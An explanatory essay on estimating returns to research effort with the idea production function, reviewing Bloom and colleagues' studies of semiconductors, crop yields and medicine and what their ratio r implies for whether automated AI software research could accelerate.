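# Estimating returns to AI research with the economics of research productivity

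## Research productivity and the returns to research effort

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given quantity of research yields. Economists have measured it for computer chips, crops, medicine and whole national economies, and have mostly found it falling. Chips and crop yields kept improving at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, but only because more and more people worked on them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported falling research productivity everywhere they looked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the central study in this literature.

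Researchers who study AI now use the same methods to estimate how much additional research improves AI software. These estimates matter because AI systems have begun to do some of that research themselves. Better software could therefore add to research effort, which could improve the software further. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends largely on one ratio, the returns to research effort (r).

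### The idea production function

Economists call the equation that ties the pace of progress to the research behind it an idea production function. In the form that descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, it is:

g_A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology that researchers are trying to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. For AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same capability takes half the computing power. g_A, on the left, is the growth rate of A, say 5 percent a year. S is research effort, which one can think of as a number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

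The two exponents carry the economics. The first, λ, is the percentage rise in new ideas from one percent more effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much this year. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and at 0.5 a doubling of the staff adds only about 41 percent. The second exponent, β, measures how much harder the next step gets as the technology advances. When β is 1, a team of fixed size achieves half the growth rate once A has doubled; when β is 2, it achieves a quarter. At β = 0 past progress makes no difference to the growth rate, and a negative β would mean that earlier discoveries make further percentage gains easier. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β.)

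In the 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology (A) divided by research effort (S). If 100 researchers once kept a technology growing at 2 percent a year and it now takes 400, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, even though the technology is still growing at the same rate.

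In the main results of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors set λ to 1, which assumes that no effort is lost to duplication. They do so partly because they measure effort as research spending divided by a wage, so a less talented recruit on lower pay already counts for less than one researcher. They also expect duplication to matter most when a field doubles its staff within a year, and less when it grows gradually. There is also no agreed alternative value, and Michael Kremer considered that λ might exceed 1 because of network effects.

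### The constant-productivity hypothesis and Jones's objection

With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues test the hypothesis that β equals 0, which reduces the equation to g_A = α · S. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant percentage growth rate indefinitely, and research productivity always equals α. Economists call theories of this kind fully endogenous. They include Paul Romer's 1990 growth model and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, and Bloom and colleagues put the overwhelming majority of the previous decade's papers on economic growth in the same category. The assumption is attractive partly because it implies that a subsidy can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently enlarging the research workforce.

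If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, a country that multiplies its researchers by twenty should grow twenty times as fast. Jones argued that this "scale effects" prediction is inconsistent with the record of industrialised economies, where the research workforce had expanded greatly but growth had not risen.

The 2017 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* restates his point as a calculation using aggregate American figures. Bloom and colleagues measure progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), averaged by decade. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting growth in labour and capital. For effort, they take national investment in "intellectual property products" (mostly research and development, but also software, music, books and films). They divide it by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers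 the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that decline, and slower TFP growth for the remaining factor of less than 2.

Research productivity fell unevenly. A recovery in TFP growth raised it slightly in the 1990s, and it fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

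Both series can be criticized. Some TFP growth comes from moving workers and capital to better uses rather than from invention, and the input series leaves out research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that reasonable corrections would not change the result. That seems right for testing whether research productivity is constant, since a correction would have to remove nearly all of a 41-fold fall. But the corrections could still matter for estimating an exact value of β from the same data.

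In the late 1990s, a group of economists including Howitt defended the hypothesis by suggesting that an economy may add products as it grows. If it has 23 times as many researchers and 23 times as many products, the number of researchers per product has not changed, and research productivity could be constant for each product even though the national figures appear to show a collapse. Aggregate data cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues examined particular chips, crops, diseases and firms.

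Research productivity might also fall within every product line but hold steady overall because entirely new lines are invented, from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Case studies of individual lines would miss this effect, but the aggregate series would reflect it, because national TFP growth includes whatever new lines contribute. The aggregate series shows no sign that new lines have kept research productivity steady.

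Jones kept the idea that research drives growth but dropped the assumption of constant research productivity. Theories with β above 0 are now called semi-endogenous growth theories. In them, steady growth requires ever-increasing research effort.

### Why r is a ratio of two growth rates

How much more effort? Taking logarithms of the idea production function turns its products into sums, and tracking each term over time then gives:

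growth rate of g_A = λ · g_S − β · g_A

Here g_S is the growth rate of research effort. The first term on the right is the push from an expanding research workforce, and the second is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. When they cancel, the growth rate of A stays constant, a state that economists call balanced growth. Setting the left side to zero and rearranging:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_S = r · g_S

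So r = λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. When g_S is steady and β is above 0, the growth rate of A tends towards r · g_S. If A grows faster than that, the rising difficulty of research outweighs the growth in effort and A's growth slows. If A grows more slowly, its growth speeds up.

With this result, we can measure r from two growth rates without knowing α or separating λ from β. The growth rates cannot separate λ from β, because λ = 1 with β = 2 fits a ratio of 0.5 exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1. Setting λ to 1 in a balanced-growth calculation therefore changes the estimate of β but not of r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and note that it is exact on a balanced growth path and approximately right when the growth rate of A is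 roughly constant.

Along the balanced path, A rises in proportion to S^r, so r is also the percentage by which a permanent one percent increase in research effort eventually raises technology above the level it would otherwise have reached. The growth rate rises temporarily and then returns to where it was, whereas in the constant-productivity theories it would have risen permanently. Jones used the same reasoning to conclude that long-run growth depends on population growth. A research workforce cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely, and once the two grow at the same pace, g_A is r times the growth rate of the population.

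If a technology improves by 5 percent a year while research effort grows by 10 percent a year, r is 5/10, or 0.5, and if λ is 1, β must be 2. Effort doubles about every seven years and the technology about every fourteen, so each doubling of the technology takes two doublings of effort. If the number of researchers then stays constant, the next doubling of A takes about thirty years instead of fourteen, and by the end of it the technology's growth rate has fallen from 5 percent to 5 × 2^(−2), or 1.25 percent a year.

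For the American economy as a whole, the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' study puts β at 3.4 with λ at 1, which makes r about 0.29. The 2020 version implies an r of 0.32, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's replication gave a lower median of 0.25. If r is between 0.25 and 0.32, doubling the level of American TFP would take roughly nine to sixteen times as much research effort.

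### When better software does the research

So far effort has come from outside the model, from people whom someone decided to hire. Epoch AI considers what happens when AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A now measure how many hours of human-equivalent research a given amount of computation can produce, and let c be the stock of computing power, or compute, that runs the AI researchers. Research effort is then the product of the two, S = c · A, and putting this into the idea production function gives:

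g_A = α · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Every doubling of A now doubles the research force, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up. If r is below 1, growth slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially.

The table works this out for λ = 1, on the supposition that the first doubling of A takes one year.

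| β | r | Research productivity after each doubling of A | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Years taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | falls to 25% | falls to 50% | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 1 | falls to 50% | unchanged | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | falls to 71% | rises to 141% | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 |

In the bottom row the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and taken literally it means infinite efficiency at a finite date. Something outside the equation would slow growth well before then. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the exponents need not stay constant, and some kinds of software have an obvious ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency. An r above 1 today therefore implies that growth will speed up, without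 showing how far the acceleration would go. For a given r, a smaller λ makes both the acceleration and the fading more gradual.

Research productivity falls in every row of the table, including the one where growth explodes. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find means that β is above 0, while the threshold for acceleration is β = λ. Between these values, each gain is harder than the last, but progress still speeds up because the research force grows faster than the difficulty.

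A steep fall in research productivity also does not imply a low r. If a technology grows at a steady percentage rate, its research productivity (the growth rate divided by research effort, S) must fall exactly as fast as S rises, whatever the value of β. Bloom and colleagues similarly suspect that research productivity in semiconductors dropped so sharply because research effort grew so sharply. In their 2017 figures, research productivity fell 18-fold for chips and 41-fold for the American economy. Yet transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, which gives an r of about 5, while the economy's r is about 0.3. Estimating r requires comparing the growth of the technology with the growth of research effort. For software, Epoch AI's estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

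If human researchers did all the work and their number stayed fixed, growth would accelerate only if β were negative, a much stricter condition than β < λ. Cunningham and colleagues read the historical evidence as contradicting a negative β, for software and AI algorithms as much as for agriculture and semiconductors. The weaker condition, β < λ, depends on the assumption that a better A supplies more S.

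### What the threshold assumes

The threshold sits at exactly 1 only if compute stays fixed and software gains convert one for one into research effort.

Holding compute fixed is the cautious choice, as Epoch AI notes, because a growing stock of chips would add research effort beyond what better software supplies. The assumption also affects the conclusion when r is below 1. If compute grows at a rate g_c, effort grows at g_c + g_A, and the balanced-growth formula gives g_A = r · g_c / (1 − r). With r at 0.5, software progress would settle at the same growth rate as compute instead of dying away. An r below 1 therefore means that software cannot sustain its own growth unaided, but AI progress could continue while companies are buying chips.

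The one-for-one conversion is more fragile. It holds if AI does all the research and A measures how little compute a system needs to run, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher allows twice as many to run on the same chips. Much of the available data measures something else. Epoch AI points out that its figures for computer vision measure training efficiency, that its figures for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) measure how much experience a system needs, and that neither exactly matches the quantity in the model.

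Cunningham and colleagues state the condition without the assumption. They multiply r by two elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The first is the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, and the second is the response of research effort to AI capabilities. Growth accelerates if the product of all three exceeds 1. The simple threshold, r > 1, is the special case in which the two elasticities multiply to 1. If a 10 percent gain in efficiency brought only 5 percent more research effort, they would multiply to 0.5, and r would have to exceed 2. In their rough calibration, r is near 1, but today's feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

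One reason to expect better software to raise research effort less than proportionally is that AI researchers, human or artificial, test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Epoch AI warns that better software may do little to reduce the compute that experiments need, in which case the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A would then double the number of ideas that AI researchers propose, but the number they can test would stay roughly the same. Effective research effort would less than double, and an r somewhat above 1 would no longer be enough for acceleration.

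## The semiconductor study

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is the leading example in the published article by Bloom and colleagues, who find that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their September 2017 working paper gives the calculation in detail, and its main figures match those in *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's short summary of the article.

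### From transistor counts to research productivity

A doubling every two years is a growth rate of 35 percent a year if growth compounds continuously, or about 41 percent from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues plot transistor counts since 1971 on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and the points lie close to one. They therefore assume output grew at a constant 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, roughly a three-million-fold increase, rather than estimating a separate rate for each year or decade.

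To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues add up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. The list includes Intel and Samsung, but also companies like Fairchild and National Semiconductor that were important in 1971 and are less well known today. Some of the firms are conglomerates that do plenty of research unrelated to chips, so the researchers use patents to estimate how much of their R&D to include. If a fifth of a conglomerate's patents are in semiconductors, about a fifth of its R&D counts towards the total. They then divide the spending by the same wage series as in their calculation for the whole economy.

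Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Because the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014, doubling about every six weeks.

With output constant, the fall in research productivity is the inverse of the rise in effort. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues complain that when economists fit their definition of an idea to the historical trend, the pace of progress can no longer affect the result and only the number of researchers matters. For chips this seems only partly fair, because the straight line is a fact about transistor counts, and an 18-fold acceleration would have been impossible to miss. The complaint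 has more force against the decision to measure progress in percentages rather than in numbers of transistors, since that decision determines whether measured research productivity rises or falls.

### Which research to count

The working paper repeats the calculation with several other ways of adding up R&D. In the table below, r is the growth of transistor counts (35 percent) divided by the growth of research effort, and β is 1/r because λ is 1.

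| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
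| Intel and AMD only (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The broad measure counts all research spending by specialised chip firms and applies patent shares only to the conglomerates. The baseline is evidently this measure with every firm at full weight. The narrow measure applies patent shares to the chip firms too. At Intel, for example, semiconductors made up 75 percent of patents in 1970 but only 8 percent by 2010, so the narrow measure leaves out most of the company's later research. That is why it shows effort rising only 8-fold.

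Even the semiconductor patents of some firms may cover more than Moore's law, so the half-weight versions count only half the research of those firms. They include conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix that concentrate on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. Halving their research raises the measured increase from 8-fold to 11-fold on the narrow measure and from 18-fold to 26-fold on the broad one, so as a group they must have done a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

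The Intel-only figure is striking, but it is weak evidence about the difficulty of chip research. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the R&D that Bloom and colleagues measured that year. Dividing the growth of transistor counts by Intel's effort alone credits Intel with the whole industry's progress in 1971, when it was tiny, and with the same progress in 2014, when it was a giant. Intel therefore looks far more productive in 1971 than in 2014, even if nothing about the research has changed. On the same narrow measure, the industry's effort rose 8-fold and Intel's 347-fold. The remaining factor of about 43 comes from Intel's growing share of the industry's effort. Adding AMD doesn't fix the problem, because it was also a young firm at the time.

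These choices affect r much less than they affect the headline figure. The largest estimate of the increase in effort is 44 times the smallest, but r ranges only from 2.6 to 7.3. This is because r depends on annual growth rates, and a factor of 44 spread over 43 years adds less than nine percentage points to the annual growth rate of effort. Even the misleading Intel-only figure gives an r far above the value of about 0.3 for the American economy.

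The baseline changed a good deal before publication. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues reported that the required number of researchers had risen 75-fold and that research productivity was falling by about 10 percent a year. Another version of the abstract, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, gives 25-fold. The January draft already put the growth of transistor counts at 35 percent a year, so the revision to 18-fold must have come from the measure of research effort. If effort had grown at 10 percent a year, r would be about 3.5 instead of 5.1. Chip research therefore almost certainly had a high r compared with the whole economy, but the difference between, say, 4 and 6 doesn't deserve much weight.

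Bloom and colleagues point to one kind of error that could mislead in their favour, which is missing more of the research in the early years than in the later ones. To rescue constant research productivity, they would have to have missed about 94 percent of the research done in 1971. That's hard to believe given the older firms they include. A smaller gap would still matter for r, though. If they missed half of the 1971 total, effort rose only 9-fold and r was nearly 7. (They are less worried about knowledge arriving from other fields, since it would make chip research look more productive rather than less.)

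### The puzzle of the low β

Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for the American economy. The working paper puts β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. The chip value is the lowest in the study, apart from one version of the cotton series where β is negative. These results seem to conflict, because a low β means mild diminishing returns, yet research productivity fell faster for chips.

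The annual fall in research productivity depends on both β and how quickly the technology improves. With β at 0.2, each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity by about 13 percent. With β at 3.4, a doubling of TFP lowers it by about 90 percent. But transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, while TFP growing at 1.5 percent a year takes 46 years to double once, so the total fall was larger for semiconductors.

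If research effort in the chip industry had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, assuming β = 0.2 and λ = 1 in the idea production function. Their growth rate would have slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent, so research productivity would have fallen only fourfold. Diminishing returns are equally steep in both cases, but research productivity fell further in the real industry because its researchers made more progress.

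Bloom and colleagues attribute companies' willingness to keep paying for more research, even as each researcher achieved less, to demand. Nearly every industry uses computers, so better chips were valuable enough to justify a research force that doubled every decade. Each doubling of research effort supported about five doublings of the transistor count.

### What transistor counts leave out

Nobody buys a computer for its number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues mention computing performance per watt and the cost of information technology as other possible measures, and choose transistor count because it is the original and most famous form of Moore's law. The blog post Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again* argues that they chose the wrong output, since what matters to users and to the wider economy is computing power. ("Eroom" is Moore backwards, a name that the analyst Jack Scannell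 gave to falling research productivity in the drug industry.)

For a long time the choice made little difference. As transistors shrank they also used less power, so designers could run chips faster without overheating them. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the early 2000s, and from then on additional transistors brought smaller gains in speed. Soft Machines cites a standard computer architecture textbook, which puts annual growth in processor performance at 52 percent from 1984 to 2003, 23 percent from 2003 to 2011, and only 9 percent from 2011 to 2014.

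Bloom and colleagues respond that any slowdown would only reinforce their finding, because if output growth fell while effort rose, research productivity fell by more than 18-fold. Soft Machines agrees, and estimates that the inflation-adjusted R&D cost of doubling processor power rose by about 18 percent a year, so it doubled roughly every four years. This is a rough estimate from unsmoothed annual data, and a small part of the increase reflects rising pay for researchers, but there is no doubt that the cost rose. The blog Nintil describes the study's general approach as optimistically assuming that progress is continuing as usual and then asking what it costs.

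The answer works for a test of constant research productivity, where an optimistic assumption about output is cautious. It doesn't work for estimating r, because the same assumption biases r upwards and so overstates a technology's ability to sustain its own acceleration.

How much difference could it make? On the textbook figures, processor performance rose about 19,000-fold between 1984 and 2014. That averages 33 percent a year with continuous compounding, almost the same as the 35 percent for transistors. If effort grew at 6.8 percent a year throughout, simply dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 4.8, which looks reassuringly close to 5. But the division is only right on a balanced growth path, and performance growth fell by a factor of nearly five over the period. The equation for the growth rate of g_A takes account of this. With λ at 1, and with each change in natural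 logarithms:

β = (rise in effort + fall in the growth rate) / rise in performance = (2.04 + 1.58) / 9.87 ≈ 0.37

This makes r about 2.7, just over half the usual figure. Ending the data in 2011 gives 3.8, so the estimate depends heavily on the last three years. The calculation also treats the end of Dennard scaling as ordinary diminishing returns, when it may have been a one-off physical limit. Still, it shows that two measures of the same technology with almost the same average growth can have quite different values of r, depending on whether growth was slowing.

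Flat R&D spending is another possible cause of the slowdown. Using Bloom and colleagues' data, Soft Machines finds that inflation-adjusted R&D spending stopped growing around 2000 and rose again only from 2010, and that growth in computing power slowed soon after 2000. In the idea production function with β at 0.2, ten years of flat effort would reduce a growth rate of 35 percent to about 21 percent. Performance growth did roughly halve after 2003, but Dennard scaling ended at about the same time, so the data can't show how much of the slowdown was due to flat spending. If effort was flat for a decade, the equation implies that transistor growth should have slowed too. Fixing transistor growth at 35 percent for the whole period would hide any such slowdown.

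Performance is also an imperfect measure. The textbook series covers general-purpose microprocessors, so it misses improvements in the graphics chips that AI developers use for training, which run thousands of calculations at once. Bloom and colleagues also note that chip designers had by then shifted some of their attention from speed to saving energy. If engineers spend a year making a processor run at the same speed on half the power, a speed series shows no progress, even though the change benefits owners of laptops and data centres.

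Price is in some ways the most natural alternative, because it captures what buyers get for their money. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports rough calculations in which improvements in the price-performance of semiconductors were a major source, perhaps the main one, of similar improvements across information technology. But prices also depend on profit margins and competition. If a chipmaker loses its rivals and raises its margins, a price index will show slower progress even if the company's engineers are doing as well as before. This is a real concern because, by Soft Machines' count, the number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen to three.

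Soft Machines concluded that exponential growth in computing power had ended, because doubling processor power again would cost more than $100 billion while Intel was spending about $12 billion a year on R&D. That conclusion relies on performance data that stop in 2014 and on a guess about how much companies would spend. The data could be right about microprocessors without applying to other kinds of chip. How much companies would spend depends on demand, which was the reason research effort had grown so fast.

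### Chips and AI software

Chips resemble AI software more than crops or medicines do, since chips and AI software both improved quickly while research on them grew quickly. Applying the r of about 5 for chips to software would still be a mistake.

Bloom and colleagues picked Moore's law partly because it is a famous success. Guzey and colleagues observe that economists a century or two earlier would have had to study mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes, and that there is no evidence any of these ever grew exponentially. A technology that people study because it improved fast for a long time will tend to have a high r.

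The gap between transistor counts and performance also has a close parallel in AI. If transistor counts kept growing at 35 percent a year from 2011 to 2014, performance grew only about a quarter as fast. Algorithmic efficiency, like transistor count, is a technical measure, and a high r for efficiency would matter less if each further gain in efficiency added less to what AI systems can do.

Chip progress did not accelerate even with an r far above 1, because better chips did not automate much of the research. Engineers used faster computers to design the next generation of chips, but people still did the research, and companies had to pay for more researchers each year.

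## The crop and medicine studies

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, whereas transistor counts doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues study crops partly because there are fairly good records of both yields and research spending. They also study medicine, where progress and research effort are both much harder to measure.

### Crop yields

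The U.S. Department of Agriculture publishes each crop's average harvest per acre planted. Weather and pests make these yields vary from year to year, and a bad year lowers them far more than a good year raises them. Bloom and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the annual figures with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool, and measure output as the curve's average annual growth over the following five years. Output for 1969, for example, is the average growth from 1969 to 1974. Yield growth has averaged about 1.5 percent a year across the four crops.

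Five years is a short time for a new variety to get from a laboratory to farms across the country. Allowing for a longer delay would probably change little, though, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, it was growing at the same rate ten years earlier.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues add up public and private American research spending on each crop and divide by the wages of highly skilled workers. They leave out research on machinery, farm management and the handling of crops after harvest. Their narrow measure counts only research on seeds, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. It includes modifications that raise yields indirectly, by helping plants resist insects, tolerate herbicides or take up nutrients. The broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

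The table gives the working paper's results for 1969 to 2009. β is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth in yields, and r is 1/β.

| Crop | Research counted | Rise in effort | Research productivity | Change per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seeds only | 23.0-fold | falls 52.2-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn | Seeds and protection | 5.3-fold | falls 12.0-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
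| Soybeans | Seeds only | 23.4-fold | falls 18.7-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans | Seeds and protection | 7.3-fold | falls 5.8-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton | Seeds only | 10.6-fold | falls 3.8-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton | Seeds and protection | 1.7-fold | rises 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| Wheat | Seeds only | 6.1-fold | falls 11.7-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat | Seeds and protection | 2.0-fold | falls 3.8-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |

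Yield growth changed over time, so the fall in research productivity reflects that change as well as the rise in research effort. Corn seed research rose 23-fold while yield growth fell by a factor of about 2.3, and multiplying the two gives the 52-fold fall in research productivity. On the broad measure of research, effort rose only 5.3-fold, so with the same change in yield growth, research productivity fell 12-fold.

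Cotton yields were growing about 2.8 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, so research productivity fell only if research effort rose more than 2.8-fold. Effort rose 10.6-fold counting only seed research, but 1.7-fold counting research on pesticides and herbicides as well. Cotton research therefore became less productive by the first measure and more productive by the second.

The two measures differ so much because seed research started small. If cotton seed research grew 10.6-fold while total cotton research grew 1.7-fold, it was at most about 16 percent of the total in 1969, and the equivalent limit for corn is 23 percent. The narrow measure attributes all the yield growth around 1969 to this small group of researchers, which makes the later fall in research productivity look too steep, as in the Intel-only figures for chips.

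The broad measure fits the output better, because yield depends on controlling weeds and insects as well as on good seeds. The narrow measure already includes genetic changes that help a plant resist insects, so it makes little sense to leave out sprays that kill the same insects, even if most crop protection only prevents losses as pests adapt.

The United States introduced patent protection for plant biotechnology in 1985, which affected some crops more than others because they reproduce in different ways. Moscona (2024), in *Flowers of Invention*, found that private investment rose quickly, companies developed more new varieties of the affected crops, and yields increased. This is better evidence that research raises yields than a simple correlation between the two over time, since fertiliser and other inputs also affect harvests. Innovation also increased in some non-biological farm technologies,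 so seed research may help other kinds of farm research.

The broad measure, however, relies partly on indirect data. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues had no direct figures for how private crop-protection research was divided among crops, so they averaged three substitutes: each crop's share of crop-protection sales, of public protection research and of private seed research. Errors in this split are very unlikely to account for the whole 12-fold fall in research productivity for corn. They could matter a lot for cotton, where research productivity would have been flat if effort had risen 2.8-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The narrow measure also has gaps. For public seed research, Bloom and colleagues joined two spending series. One was about 60 percent of the other in 1997, so they scaled down the older figures to match. They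 filled in missing years by assuming straight-line changes.

On the broad measure, r is between 0.22 and 0.27 for corn, soybeans and wheat, close to the estimates for the whole American economy and far below the value of about 5 for chips. Cotton has no meaningful r because its β is negative, which probably reflects poor data or causes other than research.

All of these estimates count only American research. Alston and Pardey (2020), in *Innovation, Growth and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, describe a shift in farm research away from the United States and towards countries such as China, India and Brazil. If American farmers benefit from that work, their yields depend on a research effort that has grown faster than American research alone. The appendix by Bloom and colleagues includes a rough check for agriculture as a whole, with TFP as the output. Assuming wages rose 1 percentage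 point a year faster than in their usual series, β is 1.6 with American research and 2.7 with global research. Using global research therefore lowers r from about 0.6 to 0.4, although the two calculations cover slightly different years.

### New drugs

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the "new molecular entities" that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. These medicines, such as Zocor for cholesterol and Taxol for cancer, are not versions of an existing substance. Annual approvals have shown very little trend since 1970, although 2014 and 2015 were among the highest years. The data on research spending come from an annual survey by the industry's American trade association. The survey covers members' research in the United States and abroad but leaves out research that foreign companies do abroad.

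By 2007, research productivity had fallen 11-fold. Approvals then recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was only 5-fold. The working paper reports a 9-fold rise in effort, but it also reports growth of 6 percent a year over the whole period, which would compound to about 14-fold by 2014. The 9-fold figure therefore probably describes the rise up to 2007. A few good years for approvals removed more than half of the measured decline, so a study's result can depend heavily on when its data end.

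The drug study measures output as the number of new drugs, whereas the crop study uses a growth rate. If the FDA approves 30 drugs a year, that is 6 percent growth when there are 500 approved drugs but only 2 percent when there are 1,500. Using a growth rate would therefore have made research productivity fall further, which is why Bloom and colleagues describe their choice as conservative. But that choice also means the drug study gives no estimate of β or r. Calculating them would require deciding how many older drugs to include in the starting stock, and the results would depend on that decision.

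A count of approvals also gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Only two or three of the new drugs in any year become commercial successes. If the average new drug does more good today than in 1970, research productivity fell by less than a factor of five.

Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, point out that the spending figures come from the drug companies and that outside researchers can't verify them. Even accurate figures would not show why productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues mention work by Akcigit and Liu (2016) suggesting that companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. Such duplication would lower λ even if the next drug were no harder to find.

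### Deaths from cancer and heart disease

Drug approvals also lump together very different health conditions, so Bloom and colleagues study all cancers, breast cancer and heart disease separately. They measure progress by the years of life saved as fewer people die from a disease.

Their formula starts with a simple case. Suppose that a person has a constant annual risk δ₁ of dying from cancer and δ₂ of dying from anything else. Their life expectancy is 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), so a total risk of 4 percent a year gives 25 more years of life. Calculus then shows how much life expectancy rises if the cancer risk falls slightly:

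years of life saved = [δ₁ / (δ₁ + δ₂)] × [1 / (δ₁ + δ₂)] × [percentage fall in δ₁]

The first term is the share of deaths that cancer causes. The second is the average number of years a person loses by dying of cancer, and the third is the percentage fall in cancer mortality. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people who die of it lose 25 years on average, and cancer mortality falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.25 × 25 × 0.02 = 0.125 years per person, or 125 years per 1,000 people.

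Real death rates rise with age, so Vaupel and Canudas-Romo (2003) extended the formula with a correction that is zero if mortality falls by the same percentage at every age.

For cancer, Bloom and colleagues base mortality on the five-year survival rate after diagnosis among patients aged 50 and over. For heart disease, they use the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from people not developing the disease. The cancer measure therefore misses prevention, and screening can raise it by moving the diagnosis earlier. The heart disease measure includes prevention, but also the effects of changes such as less smoking.

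Bloom and colleagues measure the output of medical research in years rather than percentages because American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Guzey and colleagues object that this is inconsistent with using percentage growth for crops.

Research spending on individual diseases is hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues count scientific papers instead. The U.S. National Library of Medicine labels papers by subject in its PubMed database, so they can count the papers about cancer in a given year. For a narrower measure, they count only papers labeled as clinical trials, which test treatments on people. Other economists have used papers to measure research output, but Bloom and colleagues use them to measure research effort and treat better survival as the output.

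| Disease and period | Effort measured by | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | All papers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | All papers | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | −6.8% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | −10.1% |
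| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | All papers | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | −7.2% |

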